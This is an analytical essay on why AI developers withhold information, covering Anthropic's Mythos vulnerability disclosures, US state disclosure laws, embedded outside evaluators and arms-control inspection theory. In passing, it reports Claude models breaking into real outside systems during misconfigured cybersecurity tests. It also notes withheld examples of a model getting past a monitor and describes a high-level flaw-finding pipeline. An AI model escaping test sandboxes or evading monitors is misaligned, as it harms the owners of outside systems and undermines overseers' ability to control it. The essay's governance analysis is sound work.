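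A developer may also stay silent because the reward for winning is very large. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, study firms that can either patent an intermediate discovery and license it, or keep it secret. From a patent, a rival learns its position in the race, so it can change its research plans and bargain harder over the licence. Firms conceal the discovery when the reward for winning is very high and the law strongly protects a firm that was using an invention before a rival patented it. When the reward is more moderate, they disclose the discovery, even under the same legal protection. If developers expect the winner of an AI race to gain an enormous amount, this is a reason to expect more secrecy as the stakes rise.

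An AI announcement may deter rivals or provoke them to compete harder, depending mainly on how far behind they think they are and whether they think they can still catch up. Provocation seems more likely among the leading developers, who are fairly close together and can often tell what to try once they know something is possible. OpenAI, for example, made a sudden effort on the Navier–Stokes problem after rumours of someone else's breakthrough. A small developer with little compute might well give up instead.

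### The Mythos announcement

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 gave rivals a real warning to respond to. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It described a few that maintainers had already fixed. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

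Anthropic also published a lot about the model's capabilities. Its *System Card* (2026) reported a "striking leap" on many benchmarks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the card ran to 244 pages and was the first that Anthropic had published for a model it was not selling. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared Mythos Preview with Anthropic's previous best model at turning flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. The older model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

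Carlini and colleagues even explained how they had searched for flaws. They put a program in an isolated environment and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. Separate copies of the model worked on different files, starting with the most promising ones, and a final copy checked their reports. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000. They also wrote that Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this work, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. This may have been the most useful detail for a competitor, because it implied that any developer making similar general progress might soon have a model that could find such flaws, or might already have one and not have tested it for this ability.

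Anthropic withheld the details of over 99% of the flaws because nobody had repaired them yet. For some of these, it published a cryptographic commitment, a short code computed from a document without revealing its contents. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the code and check that the company hasn't changed the text since. It promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software. Until then, outsiders can tell from the code only that some document exists, and they have to trust Anthropic that it describes a serious flaw.

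Cheng, Lucas and colleagues later explained in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026) that Anthropic had restricted access to the model partly because it could turn flaws into components of an attack and combine these into complete attacks. About 50 organisations got access at first, to search for flaws in their own and open-source software. They included Google, which competes with Anthropic to build frontier models. By June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company was adding about 150 organisations.

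In Ding's terms, Anthropic's return from reporting was high. Its partners were repairing software that much of the world uses, and it had promised up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay. It also got publicity and a stronger position in its discussions with the US government. Anthropic probably gave up less by disclosing than it would have if the secret could have lasted. It expected similar capabilities to spread soon, and a leak had already revealed the model's existence. The British government's AI Security Institute found that the model was a step up over earlier ones, at a time when cyber capabilities were already improving quickly (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*).

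The announcement isn't a clean test of Ding's model, because competitors could read the benchmark scores and didn't have to infer Anthropic's progress from a warning alone. It also doesn't show how often developers stay silent, since most cases of silence aren't publicly known.

Ding also describes what OpenAI did next. On April 14, a week after the announcement, OpenAI expanded a programme that gives security professionals access to its models' cyber capabilities. Later that month its chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing". The expansion may have been a reaction to Anthropic, but the programme had been running since February and OpenAI may have planned to expand it already. Giving defenders more access is also different from speeding up research, which is the response that makes warnings dangerous in the model. Showing that the announcement accelerated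 OpenAI's research would require knowing the company's plans for training and releasing models before April 7 and how they changed afterwards. Even April 7 may be too late a baseline, because OpenAI could have started reacting after the March leak.

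## Disclosure laws, trade-secret exemptions and outside evaluators

In Ding's model, reporting every danger lowers the risk of accidents if rivals can't read the reports and raises it if they can. Disclosure rules in American states roughly follow this division, though probably not for this reason. Developers have to publish general documents about risk and send officials confidential summaries about the models they use in-house.

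### What the laws require

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that describes how they decide whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous, what they do if it could be, and how they protect the weights of unreleased models. Whenever they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results.

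A rival could not learn how to train a better model from any of this. The summaries may reveal roughly what a system can do, but they are due only when the developer releases it, and by then customers can test it themselves.

The confidential summaries about internal use could reveal more, but they cover only catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape its developer's control, or carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Suppose party A has people closely supervise its secret flaw-finder and plan any attacks themselves. A could argue that the flaw-finder falls outside the definition and that A therefore has nothing to report.

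New York and Illinois reused much of California's text. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), New York's governor signed a first version in December 2025 and a negotiated replacement in March 2026. The replacement, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect in January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) followed in July 2026.

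| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers publish | A framework, and risk summaries at each release | The same | The same (the framework from 2028), plus a redacted audit report |
| Officials receive in confidence | Summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months | The same | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
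| Officials may pass to other parts of government | Incident reports and whistleblowers' reports | Incident reports and internal-use summaries | Incident reports |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |

New York and Illinois let developers redact what they publish on the same grounds as California, mainly trade secrets and security. All three states require developers to describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and to keep the original for five years. The redaction clauses don't require prior approval. Readers can therefore see that something is missing, but they usually can't check whether it was a trade secret.

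Illinois gives auditors much better access. They may read everything they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer can require them to work on its premises and forbid them to copy anything or take notes. Arms inspectors call this managed access, meaning that the host shields sensitive items but still lets inspectors find out what they need to know. The Illinois audit is fairly easy to do this way because it mainly tests whether a developer published what it had to and followed its own framework.

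The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that the developer redacts the audit report before sending it to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays can therefore read material that state officials may never see.

The European Union's AI Act requires more technical detail, but most of it goes only to officials. Developers of general-purpose models must document how they trained and tested a model, and give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. They must also publish a summary of the training content. Stricter duties, including risk evaluations and reports of serious incidents, apply to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential. A voluntary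 code of practice, published in 2025, accompanies the Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a full safety framework and a report on each systemic-risk model. They publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce the risk, and may leave out sensitive commercial information.

These laws therefore expose much less than the second premise suggests, partly because developers lobbied over their contents. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York's legislature first passed an audit requirement similar to Illinois's, but that it was dropped after months of negotiations heavily influenced by the industry.

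The technology lobby also fought the Illinois bill, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not join it. Both are leading developers and presumably have valuable secrets, so their absence suggests that developers do not resist oversight in proportion to what they have to hide. The audit probably costs them less than it costs other firms, because they already work with outside evaluators. They may also have thought that a mild state law would prevent a stricter one.

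### Training data and the transparency index

The trade-secret argument has reached court over an older California law, AB 2013. It requires developers that make a generative AI system available to Californians to post documentation about the data they trained it on, according to the digest to the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53). xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued the state in December 2025, arguing that AB 2013 violates the US Constitution by taking its trade secrets without compensation and compelling it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued.

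Developers could plausibly have a competitive reason to keep their training data secret, since a rival that learned which sources were most useful could collect or buy the same ones. But AB 2013 requires only a high-level summary, and a list of broad categories would reveal little that competitors couldn't guess. The summary must also cover whether the data includes copyrighted material, which could help authors and publishers who want to sue. A developer might therefore resist this law even if it had no competitive secret to protect.

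*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives AI developers one point for each of 100 kinds of information they make public, such as where their training data came from or how much compute they used. The 13 companies it covers scored an average of 40, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the index, which revised its indicators and added companies, including xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

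Companies were most secretive about training data, training compute, and what happens after release, including how people use the models. Competitors would want to know about data and compute, which fits the third premise. The ranking fits it less well. IBM scored 95, xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle. If the value of a company's secrets drove its score, some of those five should have been at the bottom. The researchers suggest that the five want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

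### What evaluators read in confidence

Developers have been more willing to show secrets to a few outsiders than to publish them. In March 2026, Anthropic gave the evaluation group METR an unredacted report on its Claude Opus 4.6 model for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a pilot assessment at about the same time. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

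In October, however, the withheld material did affect the conclusions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with redactions, argues that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment in the company's models is very unlikely. (A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend.) It also argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm from less severe misalignment, and describes the monitoring in a long appendix. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the report's misalignment section for METR, using the company's internal version, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

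They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This doesn't establish why Anthropic withheld the examples. A description of how a model got past a monitor is embarrassing, but it may also help others get past the same monitor. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it, and did neither. If it had mainly wanted to avoid bad publicity, it would probably have cut the conclusion as well as the examples.

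Two weeks later, METR reviewed the report's section on AI that automates AI research, under different terms. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR saw a private version of the report and a lot of other non-public data. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

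Giving evaluators the right to disclose that a report was redacted protects readers and places little burden on the developer. The redacted information stays secret, but the developer can no longer remove the basis of a finding without anyone noticing. This works less well when the existence of a secret is itself sensitive. If METR wrote that an important redaction concerned cyber capabilities, for example, a competitor could infer quite a lot.

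Both companies then let evaluators work inside them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees', and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish. OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

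Delaying disclosure is often a better way to protect an advantage that depends on secrecy than redacting it. If a training method gives its owner a six-month lead, the owner can publish a full report after seven months while losing little of its advantage. But if the report warns of a danger, people may have needed that warning during the seven months.

Under these arrangements, METR's staff will learn secrets from competing companies. Each company has to trust METR not to pass its secrets to the others, and a spy interested in several frontier developers could try to recruit one person at METR. Anthropic and OpenAI evidently think the risk is acceptable, which is evidence against the third premise in cases where the audience is small and the developer controls what is published.

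Outside scrutiny can also benefit the developer, even before it begins. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three cases in which Claude models broke into real outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the tests were misconfigured. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Staff noticed the omission in August while gathering material to share with METR, before METR had examined anything. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

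In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No," objecting that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. METR has acknowledged the social ties and that it shares a research centre with some AI company employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

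METR's later reviews are some evidence that it can publish unwelcome conclusions despite those ties, but they don't answer the objection about authority. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can penalise the bank, while METR can only publish and hope that someone acts. Illinois's audit requirement partly fixes this, because from 2028 large developers must have an auditor, although they can still replace one they dislike.

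### Whether the tested model is the one on sale

An evaluation is useful to customers only if it describes the model they are using. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) checked whether outsiders could confirm this for nine companies that sell access to their own models. They scored each company on 29 questions, worth up to 37 points in total, using public documents, terms of service and ordinary access to the models. One researcher scored the companies, and the other then checked the evidence for each score.

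The average score was 16.4 points, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8. Seven of the nine companies published numerical safety results. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the model in the published evaluation.

To confirm that a model on offer is the one evaluators tested, an outsider would need an evaluation that names a fixed version, continued access to that version, and better evidence than the company's word that the weights, hidden instructions and safety filters match those tested. Only Anthropic named a fixed version, and some of its results were the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 used general names for the models, so customers choosing between dated versions couldn't tell which had produced the safety scores. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through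 ten documented releases in nineteen months.

Abraham and Bucknall measured what outsiders could check, so a company with a low score may still have good internal records. They didn't find that any company had secretly replaced a tested model with a different one.

Competitive secrecy doesn't explain most of these gaps well. A company that names the exact version it tested reveals almost nothing useful to its rivals. One hosting company, Replicate, already labels each model with a code computed from its contents and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator can return to the same version. Customers still have to trust the host to run the model described by the label, and removing the need for that trust requires cryptographic or hardware methods. Stricter rules would burden developers in other ways, with paperwork, more exposure to audits, and less freedom to change a model quickly without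 explaining themselves.

Competition better explains the restrictions on testing. Six of the nine companies had terms of service that prohibited benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way. Cohere, which had the best percentage score for transparency, bars customers from using its service for benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader terms against building competing products. Such terms help stop rivals from distilling a model, but they can also deter researchers who only want to check a safety claim. In 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access under such a clause, and news reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research, audits or governance, which would remove the obstacle without making companies disclose anything more.

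### Governments that may want the secret

Even if a confidential report doesn't leak, the government that receives it may want to use the capability it describes. If A tells its government about the flaw-finder, one agency may want the flaws repaired, while another wants to keep them for spying. The US government already weighs these interests for software flaws that its own agencies discover, through a procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

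The three state laws do not address this conflict. They all exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk, so they do not require a developer to report a risk that arises mainly from a federal agency's lawful use of its model.

They also differ in who can receive a report. California's list of what officials may pass to the federal government omits the summaries about internal use. The New York State Senate let its new office, which is part of the state's financial regulator, send those summaries to other governmental entities at its discretion. In principle, these could include an intelligence agency, and a company willing to share a summary with a financial regulator might object to that.

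A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the federal government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

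A confidential report could therefore hurt A even if B never learns of the flaw-finder, because A's own government could delay the tool's release, restrict who may buy it, or ask for exclusive use. A developer that fears this has a reason to stay silent regardless of its rivals. But a developer that wants government contracts may be keen to show what it has.

As of early November 2026, the Trump administration was refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). It may be protecting developers' secrets or its own test methods, since a developer that knows the tests can train a model to pass them. It may also want to avoid criticism. The public can't tell which, or whether the testers mainly look for dangers to fix or for capabilities to use. A rival state would probably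 assume they are looking for capabilities, so a domestic testing programme could make it more suspicious even if the testers cared only about safety.

### Why developers withhold information

Developers usually cite competition or security to justify secrecy. Critics suspect they want to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits. One redaction can serve all of these motives, so they are hard to separate, but they lead to somewhat different behaviour.

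A company protecting a competitive advantage would hide its methods, data and future products from anyone who might pass them to a rival. It would be much less concerned about sharing them with an evaluator who keeps them confidential, or about publishing facts that a rival can't use. Companies' silence about training data and compute is consistent with this, as is their willingness to give METR access.

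A company worried about misuse should hide whatever helps attackers, tell the people who can fix the problem, and publish once they have fixed it. Anthropic did this with the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found. A company that mainly feared competitors would have been less likely to give Google early access to the model.

A developer that keeps secrets to avoid embarrassment or liability is likely to withhold bad news selectively, especially from anyone with the power to punish it. The redacted Illinois audit report is the clearest case where the law permits this. An unredacted report in the attorney general's files is exempt from public-records requests, so competitors would see it only if it leaked. The law still lets the developer redact it before it reaches the attorney general. State offices get hacked, so security could justify removing a few technical details, but it would hardly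 justify removing a finding that the developer had broken its own rules. The law doesn't accept embarrassment as a ground for redaction, so a developer that wanted to hide such a finding would have to label it as something else, and the auditor would know the label was false.

Competition probably explains much of the secrecy about how developers build their models, and security much of the secrecy about particular flaws and safeguards. Cost and ordinary reluctance to be supervised seem to be better explanations than competition or security for the missing links between evaluations and products, and for opposition to audits that already protect trade secrets. This matters for the third premise because better secrecy technology would win over only developers whose real objection was to exposing their secrets, not those that objected to being caught.

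### How much secrecy security can justify

*The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) applies computer security's long-running argument about secrecy to AI. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured the whole system. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, later advised designers to assume that the enemy knows the system. Security researchers criticize designs that ignore this advice as "security by obscurity".

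Secrecy makes a well-built system harder to attack, because the attacker first has to find out how it works. The objection is to relying on secrecy, since an attacker may find a flaw that the owner has missed, and the owner may feel safe in the meantime. Hidden systems also get less outside scrutiny, so their flaws tend to last longer, and other designers can't learn from them.

This argument is a good reply to a developer that refuses to describe its safeguards at all. Anthropic's missed incident is a small example, since the company searched its own records and was wrong about what they contained. Outsiders might find similar mistakes in the monitoring that METR criticised if they could read about it.

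However, openness helps only if someone examines what has been disclosed and someone else fixes the flaws. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* cites the security expert Bruce Schneier on this point about open-source software. AI safeguards are harder to fix than most code. When researchers publish a way to make a model ignore its safety training, the developer can often block that version, but no known method guarantees that slight variations will fail. Publishing the full method may therefore help attackers for longer than publishing the details of an ordinary software flaw would.

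Security researchers have mostly settled on coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it, waits, and then publishes. An AI developer following this practice could withhold working attack methods and the exact settings of its monitors from the public for a time, while publishing how often the monitors fail and letting evaluators see the withheld details. The practice does not justify permanent secrecy about whether a safeguard works.

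Kerckhoffs's principle covers A's flaw-finder less well. It is a rule for building defences that still work after exposure, whereas A wants to preserve a weapon that would stop working. A can fully accept the principle for its own computers and still hope that B ignores it. But for everyone who runs the flawed software, A's secrecy has the same defect as a vendor's, because the flaws already exist and another developer's model may find them next month.

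## Why states refuse inspections even when they would gain from a deal

No one can force a powerful country to let in inspectors the way Illinois can force an AI developer to let in an auditor. Inspections between countries therefore happen only when every party prefers them to having no agreement.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find it puzzling that rivals so seldom agree to limit their arms. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, and two rivals that cut back in step would save a lot of money while keeping roughly the same balance of power. Each may fear that the other will cheat in secret, but a state can address that fear by allowing its rival to inspect. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse inspections because of the transparency-security trade-off, which they set out in a formal model.

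### The floor and the ceiling

The model has an arming state, which could build up its forces, and a monitor, which doesn't want it to. Without a deal, the arming state keeps trying to arm. The monitor either tolerates this or takes action that also hurts itself, such as imposing sanctions, building up its own forces or attacking. In a deal, the arming state limits its arming and the monitor gives it a better settlement of their dispute.

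If the arming state stays closed, the monitor has to rely on spies, satellites and intercepted messages. If it opens up, by admitting inspectors or reporting its activities, the monitor is more likely to notice cheating. Either way, the arming state keeps its word only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(N − V)

where:

- τ is the probability that the monitor detects an attempt to arm.
- λ is the probability that one attempt succeeds, and k is what the attempt costs.
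- δ, which is less than 1, discounts gains that arrive in the next period.
- N is what the arming state could expect from a conflict once it had armed, and V is what it gets if the deal collapses before then.
- S is how much more the two sides get between them from the deal than from its collapse.

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the largest reward the monitor can offer for good behaviour, multiplied by the chance of losing it by cheating. Suppose λ is 0.1, the reward (δS) is worth 10 and the temptation is 6.4. Then 0.1 + 0.9τ must be at least 0.64, so the monitor must detect at least 60% of attempts to cheat.

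The ceiling comes from the monitor's own temptation. Inspectors may learn where the host is weak, and beyond some point the monitor would do better by attacking, or by arming against the weak points, than by keeping the deal. Call the monitor's expected gain from that M(τ), since it rises with the amount of monitoring. Let X be what the arming state would get by throwing the inspectors out and arming openly, and P what lasting peace is worth to both sides together. A deal has to give each side at least what it could get by breaking it, so

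M(τ) + X ≤ P

Suppose P is 200 and X is 90, which leaves at most 110 for the monitor. If a conflict would be worth 106 to the monitor with no monitoring at all, and every extra 0.1 of detection adds 0.5, its temptation reaches 110 at a detection rate of 0.8. Any level of monitoring between 0.6 and 0.8 would then support a deal. If inspectors picked up twice as much useful information, the ceiling would fall to 0.4. The monitor would still need 0.6 to trust the arming state, so there would be no deal. (Inspections also change how the monitor would punish cheating, which moves the floor slightly. These figures ignore that.)

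The fourth premise of the argument about secrecy, that no available method can prove compliance without revealing the secret, means that inspectors always need to see more than a state can safely show them.

Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed nothing except whether a state was arming, a deal would always be possible, however much that state stood to gain by cheating. If the monitor noticed any attempt to cheat immediately, the cheating state would arm as fast as it would have without a deal, and the monitor would respond just as quickly. The deal would therefore put neither side at a military disadvantage, and it would save both the cost of an arms race.

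The proof assumes the monitor can react before much arming has happened. In the example, a temptation above 10 would outweigh even certain detection. Coe and Vaynman rule this out by assuming that each period is short and a single attempt rarely succeeds. That is reasonable for battleships but would be less so for an AI project that could make a decisive advance between two inspections.

Coe and Vaynman find that when both states can arm and each monitors the other, a severe trade-off for either state is enough to prevent a deal. One state with a valuable secret can therefore block an agreement even if its rival has nothing to hide.

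### How a secret advantage fits the model

An advantage that depends on secrecy can make a deal harder to reach in two ways. A state that cheats successfully may gain more from it, because the target has prepared no defence. Revealing it to inspectors may also do the state more harm, because a single look could be enough for the rival to counter it.

| | Temptation to cheat | Floor | Ceiling | Deal possible? |
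|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 6.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Inspectors learn twice as much | 6.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | No |
| Bigger prize for cheating | 7.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | No |
| Both | 7.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | No |

The bigger prize is enough to prevent the deal even if inspectors learn no more than before. It raises the floor because cheating is harder to deter. It also lowers the ceiling because the arming state could now get 91 rather than 90 by walking out, which leaves less to keep the monitor satisfied.

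However, Coe and Vaynman assume in their model that everyone finds out as soon as a state succeeds in arming, because a newly armed state wants to show its strength to get a better settlement. This assumption fits a nuclear weapon much better than party A's flaw-finder, which A wants to keep hidden.

If success stays hidden, a cheating state loses its reward only when the monitor catches it. In the example, that raises the floor only from 0.6 to 0.64. More importantly, A could keep collecting the benefits of the deal while using the flaws, so its temptation would be greater than the formula implies. On the other hand, A can't demand concessions based on a weapon it won't admit to having, so the flaw-finder is worth less to a state that wants bargaining power than to one that wants intelligence. Inspectors also get more than one chance to find a hidden system that stays in use. On balance,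 the floor is probably higher for a hidden advantage, but the model doesn't establish that.

### Iraq, the interwar navies and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three periods. In each, they ask whether governments thought they could detect cheating on their own, and if not, whether they thought inspections would expose too much.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It couldn't get this proof on its own. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war, and outsiders learned about most of its biological programme only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended.

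Very intrusive inspections could have confirmed that Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes. But inspectors would have had to investigate the office that concealed the programmes, which also ran Saddam Hussein's personal security, and search his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work. The United States was meanwhile helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. The CIA infiltrated the UN inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on Gregory Koblentz's research, report that nearly all the visits Iraq obstructed were to palaces or sites linked to the security office. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

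Coe and Vaynman conclude that, without the trade-off, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspections and the war would not have happened. The first claim is persuasive, but the second seems too confident, because a government already trying to overthrow Saddam might have found other reasons to continue.

The interwar period is a better comparison, since the same powers agreed to limit one kind of weapon but not others. The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was sure it would soon hear if another country was building one. The same governments could not agree to limit armies or air forces. Conscripts could expand an army quickly, and a factory making civil aircraft could switch to bombers.

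Inspections could probably have worked, because Allied supervision of Germany under the Treaty of Versailles had worked while it lasted. France insisted on them, but Britain refused because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty did not want anyone to see the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had guaranteed France against German attack, and the guarantee would have meant little if the French had known how low British stocks were.

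During the Cold War, talks in 1964 about freezing the number of missiles and bombers failed, while the SALT I talks produced an agreement in 1972. The 1964 proposal needed inspections, which the Soviet Union rejected and American officials privately disliked. The Soviet Union also had fewer weapons then, so a freeze would have kept it behind. By SALT I, the United States had better satellites, and the negotiators had switched from limiting missiles to limiting silos and submarines, which satellites could count. Chayes (2021) notes that nuclear systems were large and fixed at the time, and that the two sides cooperated to make satellite monitoring easier, so verification didn't depend on spying alone.

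The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated a class of land-based missiles. Satellites alone couldn't verify this because mobile launchers could move the missiles at night, so the treaty included inspections. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, since it would have let Soviet inspectors near stealth and radar technology. In the second round, the two sides settled for continuous monitoring of one missile factory in each country and narrower inspections elsewhere, with an instrument that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

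By August 1986, Soviet political leaders had also come to think that the army's secrecy mostly protected the army from embarrassment. At a Politburo meeting that month about conventional forces, the head of the General Staff objected that inspectors would "see all that shame", meaning how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were. The politicians outvoted him.

### How far the cases support the theory

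These cases are good evidence that the trade-off is real. Officials described it in private long before anyone modelled it. In a 1951 estimate, the CIA warned that more thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide things but would also expose more American secrets, and it tried to work out which side would learn more.

The cases are weaker evidence about how often the trade-off decides the outcome. Coe and Vaynman chose three settings that differed in period, weapons and countries, to see whether the theory applied widely. The arms races in those settings account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure includes all spending in races where the trade-off came up, and the trade-off may have caused much less of it. Nobody can measure a floor or a ceiling directly, so Coe and Vaynman infer them from what officials said. But a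 leader who already wants a deal has a reason to play down the risks of inspection. Gorbachev's government, for example, may have reassessed the risk because it wanted the treaty.

Public offers and refusals are also poor guides to what a government would accept. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would have considered unsafe for itself, because it expected the Soviet Union to refuse and look bad.

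Most of the secrets in these cases were weaknesses, such as empty British warehouses and gaps in Saddam's security. American stealth technology is the clearest example of a hidden strength, and negotiators found inspections that avoided it. These cases therefore support the general claim that states resist exposure, but they provide little direct evidence about a state mainly concerned with protecting a hidden superior weapon. Coe and Vaynman mention in a footnote that other researchers have modelled states that hide their strength for fear of countermeasures, even when this leads to war.

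### Where AI falls among other technologies

The trade-off is also more severe for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) rated the distinguishability and integration of 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and it affects how much monitoring an agreement needs. Integration is how widely armed forces and industry use the technology. Inspecting a widely used technology is more likely to expose something unrelated to the agreement.

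| | Easy to tell from civilian uses | Hard to tell from civilian uses |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Long-range missiles since about 1970: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections |
| Many uses | Warships and aircraft: agreements with restricted inspections or none | Cyber weapons, drones and satellites since about 1970: almost no agreements |

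Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right group, which includes anti-satellite weapons, the "dead zone". American and Soviet negotiators failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit these weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators wanted any ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections thorough enough to tell repair from sabotage could expose too much about both military and civilian uses of space. The one agreement in this group, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems.

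Military nuclear technology is just as hard to tell from civilian nuclear technology, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear technology has few uses and is usually kept separate from everything else, so an inspector who sees all of it learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe think this helps explain why so many states accepted nuclear inspections.

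They also explain SALT I differently from Coe and Vaynman, although Vaynman co-wrote both papers. In 1962, American intelligence could already identify the main Soviet launch sites, but the Soviet Union used the same rockets and facilities for missiles and spacecraft. By 1971 it was putting missiles in silos and launching spacecraft on larger rockets from separate sites. They argue that this made the missiles easier to recognise, which mattered more than better satellites. Both changes happened at about the same time, so the SALT I case can't show which was more important.

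Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. Any sign of a system's military purpose would probably be deep in its code, and states would hesitate to show that code because many other military and commercial systems could use the same methods. This prediction goes beyond their data, which leaves out technologies that only enhance weapons, such as electricity, and would therefore leave out much of AI.

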